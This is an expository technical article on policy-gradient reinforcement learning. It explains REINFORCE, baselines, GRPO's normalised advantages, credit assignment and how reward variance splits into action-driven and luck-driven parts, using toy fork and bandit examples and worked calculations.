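# When reinforcement learning credits an agent's own actions: reward variance and sparse rewards

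## How reinforcement learning turns reward into changed behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying things and receiving a numerical score for the results. The program is the agent, the score is the reward, and everything the agent acts on is the environment. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board games and video games, steer robots and, more recently, answer questions in ordinary language.

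A reward gives an agent less information than a demonstration does, because it scores the action the agent took without showing which action was right. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) contrasts reinforcement learning with imitation learning, in which a program learns from the discrepancy between its own behaviour and an expert's demonstration. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to work out from many scores which of its actions to repeat. Whether it can do that depends on how the scores vary from one action to another.

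### A fork and two corridors

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy problem in which the agent's first choice alone determines the outcome. A version with only two moves is enough to define the field's vocabulary. The agent starts at a fork and goes up or down into a corridor. It then makes one more move, keeping to the left or right wall, and reaches the end. The reward is 1 at the end of the upper corridor and 0 at the end of the lower one, whichever wall the agent follows.

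A *state* is the situation the agent is in. In this example, the states are the fork, the upper corridor and the lower corridor. An *action* is one of the choices the agent has in a state. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A beginner's policy might give the same probability to every action in a state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. An *episode* is one complete run, from the fork to the end of a corridor.

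The *return* is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. Often researchers *discount* it, which means that they multiply each reward by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an episode that goes up has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from the fork and a return of 1 from the corridor, where the reward is one step nearer. With γ = 1, there is no discounting and both returns are 1. The numbers that follow use γ = 1, which is also the usual choice in training language models, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

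The *value of a state*, V(s), is the agent's average return from state s if it follows its current policy. The *value of an action*, Q(s, a), is its average return if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The *advantage* of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same state. For the even-odds policy, these three quantities are as follows.

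| State | Action | Q | V | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | up | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Fork | down | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Upper corridor | left or right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower corridor | left or right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upper corridor has a high value, but no action in it has any advantage. Values and advantages also change as the policy changes. Once the agent goes up nine times in ten, the value of the fork is 0.9, the advantage of going up has shrunk to +0.1, and the advantage of going down has fallen to −0.9.

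### The REINFORCE update

The agent doesn't know any of the numbers in that table. It has only the episodes it lives through. Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly from those episodes, and the oldest and plainest of them is REINFORCE, which comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After an episode, the algorithm makes this change for each action the agent took:

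change in parameters = step size × return × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

or, in symbols, Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s), where θ stands for the parameters, α for the step size and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters so that this action becomes more likely. The return sets how far to move. A positive return makes the action more likely in that state, a negative return makes it less likely, and a return of zero leaves the policy alone. The logarithm is there to correct for rarity: the gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, so an action that the agent seldom takes gets a bigger push on the occasions when it does take it.

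Suppose a single parameter θ governs the choice at the fork, with the probability of going up equal to 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, the agent is equally likely to go up or down, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for going up and −0.5 for going down. If the agent goes up and collects its reward of 1, a step size of 0.5 raises θ by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of going up rises from 50% to about 56%. If it goes down, the return is zero and θ doesn't change. After enough repetitions, the agent goes up nearly every time.

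The same return of 1 also multiplies the gradient for the agent's second move, in the corridor. If the agent kept to the left wall, the probability of keeping left also rises from 50% to 56%, even though the choice of wall did not affect the reward. When the agent keeps right in a later episode, the update favours that choice instead. These effects balance on average over many episodes, but any particular run of episodes can leave the policy with an accidental preference. The formula compares an action with its alternative only through this averaging. Williams showed that updates of this form follow the gradient of expected reward on average, both in tasks with immediate reward and in certain limited kinds of task with delayed reward. However, an agent learns from samples, and the updates they produce can differ from that average.

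A *baseline* makes the comparison more explicit. It is a number that doesn't depend on the action taken, and the algorithm subtracts it from the return before the update. The original REINFORCE algorithm included one, and the "offset reinforcement" in its acronym is the reward minus this baseline. The simplest baseline is the average reward over a batch of episodes. A better one is the value of the state, because the return minus V(s) is a one-sample estimate of the advantage.

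When the baseline is the state's value, it equals 0.5 at the fork. An upward episode then moves θ by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = +0.125. A downward episode moves it by 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5), which is also +0.125. Each kind of episode raises the probability of going up to about 53%, whereas before only the successes had any effect. In the upper corridor the baseline is 1, so the return minus the baseline is 0 and the agent never develops an accidental preference for one wall. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the actions' probabilities always sum to one, but it reduces the scatter around that average. Lambert notes that the scatter is worse when rewards are sparse (zero on nearly every attempt), because the returns are then zeros and ones instead of closely clustered numbers.

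Another family of methods learns the values first and derives behaviour from them. In temporal-difference learning, after each step the agent moves its estimate of V(s) towards r + γV(s′), the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. Q-learning does the same for action values, using the highest action value in the new state. A reward therefore affects the estimates for later states before those for earlier ones, so in the example the upper corridor's value must rise before the fork's can.

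### Scoring answers against each other

In most reinforcement learning for language models, the prompt is the state and the model's whole answer is the action, although the model generates it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each sampled answer is called a *rollout*. Once the answer is complete, a second model trained to judge answers or a program that checks them assigns the reward.

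For some years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that takes its baseline from a learned value function and limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to do mathematics, raises two objections to the value function. It is typically another network about as large as the policy, which costs memory and computation. And since usually only the last token earns a reward, a value function that is accurate at every token is hard to train. The paper's replacement is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

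Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token in the answer receives this same number.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the case where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125. The variance is 1/8 × 7/8 ≈ 0.109, and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 0.331. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each of the seven wrong answers has an advantage of (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they must. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on how the programmer computes the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the variance gives advantages of about +2.47 and −0.35.

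So the one success gets a strong push upwards and each failure gets a weak push downwards. If four of the eight answers are correct, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. If seven are correct, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. The rarer outcome always gets the larger push. When all eight rewards are equal, every numerator is zero, so the group gives no push.

Dividing by the standard deviation is debatable. Without it, the single success in eight would have an advantage of 0.875, which is 1.75 times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group. The division raises that ratio to 2.65, giving extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for that reason. Lambert sees a drawback to dropping it, since a hard prompt on which one attempt in many succeeds may be the one the model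 can learn most from.

GRPO keeps clipping, PPO's limit on the size of the change. For each token, the algorithm divides the token's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that produced the answer. Once this ratio has risen by a set proportion for a token with a positive advantage, or fallen by that proportion for a token with a negative advantage, the gradient for that token drops to zero until the next batch of answers.

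The method worked when it was first used. *DeepSeekMath* describes training a model with 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each scored by a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set. Comparing the model before and after training shows that the procedure as a whole helped, but not which rewards on which prompts produced the improvement.

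### Finding reward, and knowing what earned it

An agent can fail to learn because it never encounters a reward, which is a failure of *exploration*. It can also fail because it receives rewards but cannot identify which of its actions produced them, which is a failure of *credit assignment*.

An agent that acts at random sometimes earns enough reward to learn from. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. At first it switches the heater on and off at random and the temperature swings wildly, but the temperature passes through the target band now and then, so the thermostat earns some reward. A combination lock is at the other extreme. If only one code in a million earns a reward, an agent that guesses at random will see almost nothing but zeros, and no update rule can strengthen an action that the agent has never taken.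 But if it does find the code, and entering a code counts as one action, it is clear which action earned the reward.

At the fork, by contrast, an agent with even odds finds the reward in half of its episodes, so exploration is no obstacle. Plain REINFORCE still strengthens the pointless move in the corridor along with the useful one at the fork. The term "credit assignment" goes back to Marvin Minsky, who described the difficulty in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues quote his observation that each eventual success involves "a vast number of internal decisions". They add that real tasks tend to give late, noisy feedback with little sign of what caused it, which makes it hard to tell a good decision from a lucky outcome. They also say that each action affects a smaller part of the result as tasks become more complex.

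This problem is acute for language models. A correct answer may contain a wrong turn, a correction and a lot of padding, yet GRPO gives every token the same advantage of +2.65. One remedy, which *DeepSeekMath* also explores, is to have a reward model score each reasoning step, so that a token's advantage depends only on the scores from its own step onwards. This shifts the difficulty to the reward model, which has to judge unfinished answers.

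If we change the example once more, so that a coin toss at the end of the episode decides whether the agent gets 1 or 0 regardless of which way it went, rewards are as plentiful as before. After every reward of 1, plain REINFORCE raises the probability of whatever the agent had just done, by the same amount as when going up caused the reward. Over many episodes, these increases should favour no particular direction, whereas in the original example they reliably favour going up.

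## What the equations say: reward counts only where actions change it

One line of algebra proves that updates driven by pure luck cancel on average. A few more lines give the size of the average update and how much luck makes individual updates vary around it.

### Why a constant drops out

Let Z(a) stand for ∇ log π(a | s), the gradient in the REINFORCE update. If the agent goes up at the fork with probability 0.9, Z is +0.1 for going up and −0.9 for going down. Their average, weighted by each action's probability, is zero: 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

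This holds for every policy and every state. Because ∇ log π equals ∇π / π,

E[Z] = Σ π(a | s) · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

where E is the average over the policy's actions and Σ is the sum over them. The probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of a fixed number is zero.

Adding an amount b to every return changes the average update by b × E[Z], which is zero. Weaver and Tao (2001) prove this for a constant b in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The proof also works if b depends on the state or is random, provided that its average in that state is the same for every action. So neither the coin toss nor the points the agent collected before it reached the fork affect the average update. They still affect each single update, which is why a policy can drift even under a constant reward.

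### The average update as a covariance

In one state, the average direction of the REINFORCE update is the average of Q(s, a) × Z(a). Because Z averages to zero, this is the same thing as the covariance of Q and Z, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

g = E[QZ] = E[QZ] − E[Q]E[Z] = Cov(Q, Z) = E[AZ]

If every action has the same value, the covariance is zero. A lemma in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) makes the point visible by writing the covariance as a sum over pairs of actions:

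Cov(Q, Z) = Σ π(i) π(j) × (Q(i) − Q(j)) × (Z(i) − Z(j)), over all pairs i < j

This expression depends only on gaps between actions. At the fork, one parameter governs two actions and Z(up) − Z(down) is always 1, so g = p(1 − p)Δ, where p is the probability of going up and Δ is the gap in value between the two actions. If Δ = 1, g is 0.25 when both actions are equally likely and 0.09 when the agent goes up 90% of the time.

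The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a ceiling on g. It states that the average product of two quantities is at most the product of their root-mean-square sizes (the square root of the average square). Let u be a vector of length one that points along g. Then

‖g‖ = E[A (u·Z)] ≤ √E[A²] × √E[(u·Z)²] ≤ √E[A²] × √E[‖Z‖²]

The last step holds because a component of a vector is never longer than the vector itself. E[A²] is the *between-action variance*, which is the variance in expected return across the actions the policy might take in this state. So the average update is at most the square root of the between-action variance, multiplied by the root-mean-square size of the log-probability gradient. At the fork with even odds, both factors are 0.5 and their product is 0.25, which is exactly g.

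With more actions, g can fall well below the ceiling. Suppose a vehicle can go left, straight on or right, and its only parameter shifts probability from left to right. When the three actions are equally likely, Z is −1 for left, 0 for straight on and +1 for right. If an obstacle ahead means that left and right earn 1 and straight on earns 0, the between-action variance is 2/9. Yet g is zero, because a small shift in probability from left to right doesn't change the expected reward. *AWPO* (2025) accounts for such cases by including a correlation between the advantage and a rescaled Z in its expression for the gradient's length.

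So a large variance in reward doesn't guarantee a large update. *MMR1* (2025), which proposes choosing training prompts by the variance of their rewards, assumes that the squared length of the gradient is at least some fixed multiple of that variance. The vehicle is a counterexample, and so is the coin toss, where rewards vary widely and g is zero. A policy with a separate parameter for each action does satisfy such a bound if the rewards contain no luck, but the multiple is the smallest action probability, which is tiny when there are many actions.

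If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model answers correctly with probability p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average Z of right answers and the average Z of wrong ones. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) derives a related bound for groups of sampled answers. The bound is largest at p = 1/2 and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) has √(p(1 − p)) in place of p(1 − p), the result of dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) extends the argument to the speed of training in language models.

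### Three sources of variance in the return

The law of total variance splits the variance of any quantity into the variance of its group averages and the average variance inside the groups. Grouping returns by state, and then by action within each state, gives

Var(G) = Var[V(s)] + E[Var(Q(s, a) | s)] + E[Var(G | s, a)]

These terms are the differences between states, the between-action variance, and the *within-action variance*, which is the variation that remains once state and action are fixed.

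For example, suppose that in half of all episodes a sign at the fork means the agent will get 10 extra points whichever way it goes, and that a coin toss at the end adds or subtracts 1 point. If the agent is equally likely to go up or down, the fork is worth 10.5 points with the sign and 0.5 without it, so the differences between states contribute a variance of 25. Going up is still worth 1 point more than going down, so the between-action variance is 0.25. The coin contributes a within-action variance of 1. The total is 26.25, of which less than 1% comes from the agent's choice.

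Subtracting a baseline equal to the value of the state removes the 25. The between-action variance is the E[A²] in the ceiling on g, so when it is zero, the average update is zero. The within-action variance doesn't change g, but it makes individual updates vary more around g. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that using a sampled return instead of the exact advantage increases the variance of the update by the average of the product of Z² and the within-action variance.

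Differences in value between states help the agent learn the choices that lead to those states, but not the choices it makes after reaching them. At the fork, the gap in value between the two corridors is the between-action variance. Once the agent is inside either corridor, that gap doesn't help the agent learn which move to make.

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how large such terms are. They split the variance of the gradient estimate, G × Z, instead of the variance of the return, which moves the effect of V(s) to a different term. Without a baseline, a large V(s) multiplies a Z that differs from action to action, which increases the variance from sampling actions. In a simulated task with a moving point mass, that part of the variance was by far the largest without a baseline. With the state's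 value as the baseline, it fell far below the part that comes from events after the action. Later events also dominated the variance on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, when the agent learned from discounted returns. Several research groups had proposed baselines that depend on the action as well as the state, but Tucker and colleagues found that such a baseline could remove little of the remaining variance on these tasks. They expected better estimates of the state's value to help much more.

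### The best baseline

The state's value is a good baseline, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as the one that minimises variance. That is a simplification. For a choice between two actions with immediate reward, Weaver and Tao rederive a formula that Peter Dayan published in 1990:

b* = π(a₀) × E[r | a₁] + π(a₁) × E[r | a₀]

Dayan's baseline is the average reward with the two probabilities swapped. At the fork, when the agent goes up nine times in ten, the state's value is 0.9 and Dayan's baseline is 0.1. With the value as baseline, an upward episode gives a gradient of (1 − 0.9) × 0.1 = 0.01 and a downward one gives (0 − 0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.81. With Dayan's baseline, the two gradients are (1 − 0.1) × 0.1 and (0 − 0.1) × (−0.9), which are both 0.09. The average gradient is 0.09 with both baselines, but with Dayan's it is the same in every episode. When the agent is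 equally likely to go up or down, the two baselines are equal.

Weaver and Tao show that in tasks where the agent acts indefinitely, the constant baseline with the least variance approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor γ approaches 1. This happens because, with little discounting, so many rewards follow each action that their average settles at the long-run level, whatever the first few were. They prove the result for each term of the gradient estimate and leave the covariances between terms to a separate report.

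They checked the theorem on a three-state system, computing 300 gradient estimates for each of a range of constant baselines. At γ = 0.4, the best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward, and at γ = 0.99 it was very close to the average reward. In a harder task, where the agent pushes a puck across a plane towards a target, subtracting a running average of the reward made learning more consistent across runs.

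### A controlled experiment in every state

The update depends on a covariance, which may not reflect cause and effect. In hospital records, a drug can appear harmful because sicker patients receive it more often. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem when the agent draws its actions at random with probabilities that depend only on the state. Over many visits to the same state, only the draw determines which action the agent takes, as a coin toss assigns patients to treatments in a clinical trial, so any difference in average return between actions is an effect of the action.

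In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) define the causal effect of an action as the expected return after taking it minus the expected return when the agent behaves as it normally would, which is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). They assume that the agent observes the full state, which leaves no hidden common cause of action and return, and they point out that the definition therefore needs no further tools from causal inference. Recordings of a human driver might not meet this condition, since the driver may have reacted to things that the recording leaves out.

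Randomising actions protects the comparison between actions in one state, but an agent can still form false associations across states. *Breaking Habits* (2025) discusses "policy confounding", in which an agent's own behaviour creates a spurious correlation. For instance, an agent that always passes a red door on its way to the goal might come to treat red doors as valuable.

### Why later choices count as noise

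The advantage also takes the agent's later behaviour as given. When the agent chooses at the fork, it hasn't yet drawn its next action, so the effect of that later draw on the return counts as luck for the choice at the fork. The third term of the variance split therefore includes randomness from the agent's own later actions as well as from the environment. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) instead splits the return into an average, the effects of all the agent's actions, and the effects of nature's actions.

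An example from Pan and colleagues shows how much later steps can add to the variance of the return. At every step the agent chooses up, which earns 1, or down, which earns 0, and both lead to the same next state. Suppose there are 100 steps and the agent is equally likely to choose either action at each. The first choice has a between-action variance of 0.25. Each of the other 99 choices also adds 0.25 to the variance of the return, so the total is 25. The first choice therefore accounts for only 1% of the variance in the return that REINFORCE uses at the first step, even though the environment has no randomness.

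Li (2026) proves the general version of this in *The Variance of Thought*. If the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting, the variance of the return is the sum of the average between-action variances at all the remaining steps. A language model solving a problem by itself meets these conditions, because each new token is simply added to the text. Li concludes that suppressing all the variance in the return would remove the signal along with the noise, since every part of that variance is the signal for some decision.

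The agent needs the most attempts when every later choice has to be right. Li considers a series of two-way choices in which a perfect run earns 1 and any mistake means a reward of 0. Suppose the agent picks each option with equal probability and its first choice was right. With three choices remaining, it takes 28 such attempts before the estimated advantage of that first choice is as large as its standard error. With ten remaining, it takes about 4,100. Learned values can reduce the number of attempts by giving the agent an estimate at the next state, but Li notes that here the errors in those estimates must be small relative to the probabilities of success, which may themselves be very small.

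Some of this noise can be removed because the policy's action probabilities are known. *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (Cheng, Yan and Boots, 2019) uses estimated action values at later steps to cancel part of the variance that later actions cause. The method works best when the environment is close to deterministic, because it can't average over chance events whose probabilities are unknown.

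Dividing a task into more decisions makes each one harder to credit. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2021) proves that when an agent acts once every δ seconds in an environment with some irreducible luck, the variance of the plain policy-gradient estimate is at least a constant divided by δ. Standard simulated robot tasks use steps between 0.008 and 0.05 seconds, and this minimum is 6.25 times higher at the shorter step than at the longer one. The paper also cites earlier proofs that the values of different actions converge as δ shrinks, because an action that lasts a few milliseconds hardly affects the outcome. Between-action variance therefore falls while the variance from luck remains.

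### Amount and share

The amount of between-action variance limits the size of the average update, and its share of the variance left after subtracting the baseline determines how many samples the agent needs to distinguish that average from noise.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, with mean rewards of 1.0 and 0.8. The gap is 0.2, so the between-action variance is (0.2/2)² = 0.01. Each reward also includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ of either 1 or 0.1, so the within-action variance is σ². After n trials, half with each action, the standard error of the measured gap is 2σ/√n. The gap equals two standard errors when n = 16σ²/0.2², which is four times the ratio of within-action to between-action variance.

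| | Luck with σ = 1 | Luck with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Between-action variance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Within-action variance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Between-action share | about 1% | 50% |
| Average gradient | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of one trial's gradient | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance that one trial's update goes the wrong way | 46% | 16% |
| Trials until the gap is two standard errors | 400 | 4 |

The gradients in the table assume a single parameter, as at the fork, and a baseline of 0.9, the average reward. Both agents improve at the same average rate. But a single update is little better than a guess for the agent with more luck, and it needs a hundred times as many trials to know which action is better. (Four trials suffice for the other agent only if it happens to take each action twice.)

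The baseline matters most when there is little luck. If the agent with σ = 0.1 used no baseline, it would multiply returns near 1 by gradients of +0.5 and −0.5, and the standard deviation of one trial's gradient would rise from 0.05 to about 0.45. It would need about 330 trials before the average update was two standard errors from zero. With σ = 1, dropping the baseline less than doubles the number of trials needed, because most of the scatter comes from luck, which a baseline can't remove.

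Multiplying every reward or the step size by 10 makes the average update 10 times as large and leaves the share unchanged. So a programmer can easily make up for a small amount of between-action variance, but a small share requires more samples or less noise. *SPEED-RL* (2025) uses a ratio of this kind, the squared length of the gradient divided by the variance of its estimate, to measure how informative a prompt is. As that ratio approaches zero, the expected improvement from a single step becomes negligible.

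Noise in the reward can come from the scoring as well as from the environment. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes training a model to make slides with a six-component reward. Three of the components are nearly deterministic, and those that a language model scores have noise with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Learning doesn't change abruptly when the variance of this noise passes the variance in true quality (a 50% share), although the paper describes learning as unreliable beyond that point. The agent with a 1% share can still learn if it gets enough trials and takes small enough steps.

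### What GRPO's division does to the signal

In a large group of rollouts from one state, the mean reward that GRPO subtracts approaches V(s). The standard deviation that it divides by approaches √(B + W), where B is the between-action variance and W is the within-action variance. Luck averages out over the rollouts that share an action, so the average push that action a receives is

A(s, a) / √(B + W)

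The root-mean-square size of A across actions is √B, by definition. The typical average push is therefore √B / √(B + W), which is the square root of the between-action share. In the example, this push is about 0.1 when the share is 1% and about 0.71 when the share is 50%. Without dividing by √(B + W), it would be 0.1 in both cases.

The division thus makes the average update depend on the share rather than the absolute amount, so multiplying all rewards by 10 no longer changes anything. But individual pushes always have a root-mean-square size of 1 unless the rewards are all equal. If the two actions were equally good and rewards differed only by 0.001 through luck, GRPO would still give every rollout a push of ordinary size, in a random direction. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the formula with a small constant added to the standard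 deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The constant dampens such pushes only if it is large compared with the reward differences caused by luck.

When a deterministic checker scores a language model's answers, the share depends on what counts as an action. If the action is the whole answer, there is no within-action variance and the share is 100%. That doesn't make learning quick, because the number of possible answers is enormous and the rule of 400 or 4 trials applies to a choice between two. If the action is a single token, the agent's later tokens also affect the reward, so the share for most tokens is likely to be small.

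### Noise grows as the policy improves

The share of reward variance that comes from the agent's actions also changes during training. In the two-action example, the between-action variance is p(1 − p)Δ², where p is the probability of the better action. It falls as the agent learns to prefer that action, while the variance from luck stays the same. The gradient from a single trial therefore becomes less reliable as the agent improves. With σ = 1 and Dayan's baseline, its variance is 100 times its squared average when p = 0.5, about 280 times when p = 0.9 and about 2,500 times when p = 0.99.

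Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, study this ratio of variance to squared gradient in control tasks, where actions are continuous numbers such as forces. The policy has an average action for each state and adds normally distributed variation with standard deviation σ. They calculate the ratio exactly for linear and polynomial systems instead of estimating it from samples. In a one-step linear task where the spread of the starting states, σ₀, is much larger than σ, the ratio grows in proportion to σ₀²/σ², so halving σ quadruples it. The best policy in these tasks has no variation, so the ratio increases without limit as training approaches it.

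On a task with 30 steps, updates that used the exact gradient converged smoothly, while updates that used sampled gradients began to oscillate near the optimum. In another task, a single noisy step reduced σ so far that the policy collapsed. Larger batches delayed the collapse and the exact gradient prevented it, which is good evidence that sampling noise caused it.

These calculations are for plain REINFORCE without a baseline. The systems respond deterministically to the agent's actions, so much of the noise comes from differences between starting states. Han and Yang show that in the linear task an exact baseline can stop the blow-up as σ shrinks, but a baseline with a persistent error may not. Rewarding the policy for keeping some randomness also helps, because the ideal σ is then above zero. They leave open a general proof of how the ratio relates to instability.

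Earlier measurements on larger networks are consistent with this. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared gradient estimates from about 2,000 state–action pairs, a usual number at the time, with a reference gradient from ten million. On simulated robot tasks, the estimates aligned poorly with the reference, sometimes with zero or negative correlation, and the alignment got worse as training went on. The agents still improved, which can happen if many poor estimates are slightly right on average. Agents trained without a baseline ended with rewards almost ten times worse.

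The variance at the start of training doesn't determine how fast an agent will learn, because it changes during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a case where a policy first concentrates on a mediocre answer. If that answer is worth 0.5 and the best one is worth 1, the between-action variance is 0.0625 when the policy gives each answer half the time. It falls to about 0.0025 once the policy gives the mediocre answer 99% of the time, and progress towards the best answer is slow from there. In the paper's analysis, a reward that undervalues the mediocre answer has a lower variance at the start, but training reaches the best answer sooner because the policy never concentrates on the mediocre one.

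## Constant and bounded rewards: proofs and small simulations

If both corridors in the fork example gave a reward of 1, the agent would have nothing to learn. The average REINFORCE update would be zero, because the updates for different actions cancel on average when every action has the same return. But without a baseline, the agent would still change its policy after every episode, and those changes can accumulate.

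### A policy that always earns +1

As before, a single parameter θ sets the probability of going up, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and the step size α is 0.5. This example leaves out the agent's second move. When both actions earn a reward of 1, going up changes θ by α(1 − p) and going down changes it by −αp.

The agent starts at θ = 0 and happens to go up, which raises θ to 0.25 and p from 50% to 56.2%. If it goes up again, θ gains another 0.5 × 0.438 = 0.219 and p reaches 61.5%. If it goes down instead, θ loses 0.5 × 0.562 = 0.281 and p falls to 49.2%, slightly below where it started. The downward step is larger but less likely, and the expected change in θ is zero: 0.562 × 0.219 − 0.438 × 0.281 = 0.

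The average step is zero for every p, but the variance is not:

variance = α²[p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = α²p(1 − p)

So θ takes a random walk. Under the standard approximation of the walk as continuous diffusion, the policy takes about 24/α² episodes on average to reach 90% in either direction. That is roughly 95 episodes with a step size α of 0.5 and 2,400 with a step size of 0.1. If going up were better by 1 point, the average update would take the policy from 50% to 90% in about 13/α episodes, or 27 and 133 for the same step sizes. Cutting the step size to a fifth therefore makes real learning five times slower but aimless drift 25 times slower, which is one reason small steps are safer.

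The policy never settles. Because the average step is zero, θ is a martingale, and a martingale whose steps have a maximum size either converges to a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. θ can't converge, because its steps don't shrink to nothing at any finite value. So with probability 1, the agent alternates forever between being nearly certain to go up and nearly certain to go down. It spends most of its time near these extremes, where the steps are smallest.

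Subtracting the mean reward stops the drift immediately, as it did for the choice of wall in the upper corridor. An agent that has to learn its baseline still drifts a little at first. If the reward is always 1 and the baseline starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward, the baseline's error shrinks by 10% each episode, and the total drift has about the same variance as five episodes of drift without a baseline. If the baseline stays wrong by 0.1, the variance per step is 1% of what it would be without a baseline.

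### Baselines that are too low

Whether a baseline is too low or too high also matters, even when the error is the same size. Suppose the agent goes up 90% of the time and earns either +1 or −1 regardless of its action.

| Reward for every action | Change in θ after going up (90%) | Change in θ after going down (10%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.05 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.15 |
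| −1 | −0.05 | +0.45 | 0 | 0.15 |

Constant rewards of +1 and −1 give updates with the same mean and variance. But with +1, most episodes make the agent's usual choice more likely, and only a rare episode reverses this. With −1, most episodes make the usual choice slightly less likely.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied how this difference affects learning. They call the first pattern *committal* behaviour, because the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, and the second *non-committal*. A baseline that is too low has the same effect as adding a positive constant to every reward, so it makes an agent more committal.

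To separate this effect from variance, they first calculated the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient, then moved it up or down by the same amount. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so both changes increase the variance equally. They first tested this on a three-armed bandit, where the agent makes a single choice among three actions ("arms"), here worth 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy chose the best arm about 0.6% of the time and the worst about 88%. They ran each baseline 15 times. Some runs ended up choosing the arm worth 0.7 when the baseline was 0.5 below the minimum-variance one, but every run found the best arm when it was 0.5 above. With the minimum-variance baseline itself, some runs ended up choosing the wrong arm. With the policy's average reward, a more common baseline, every run found the best arm, though slowly.

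These runs used the *natural policy gradient*, which corrects the gradient for how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. With two actions and one parameter, it divides the ordinary update by p(1 − p). This cancels the factor that makes ordinary updates small when a policy is nearly certain, so an agent with exact gradients learns much faster, but with sampled gradients it also enlarges sampling errors.

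The clearest example is a two-armed bandit in which the better arm always pays 1 and the worse arm always pays 0. If p is the probability of choosing the better arm and b is the baseline, the natural gradient update is

- α(1 − b)/p after choosing the better arm
- αb/(1 − p) after choosing the worse arm

The average change in θ is always +α, which favours the better arm. But if b = −1, choosing the worse arm changes θ by −α/(1 − p), so the agent becomes more likely to choose it again. Chung and colleagues ran this bandit 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse arm.

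Those agents were stuck on the worse arm. Chung and colleagues prove that with any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, there is a positive probability that the agent chooses the worse arm forever. Each such choice lowers θ by at least a fixed amount, so the chance of trying the better arm shrinks exponentially. The sum of those chances is finite, so there is some probability that the agent never tries the better arm. For example, with b = −1, a step size of 0.5 and even odds at the start, multiplying the probabilities of choosing the worse arm at every step gives a 24% chance that this happens. With a step size of 0.1, the chance is about 0.2%.

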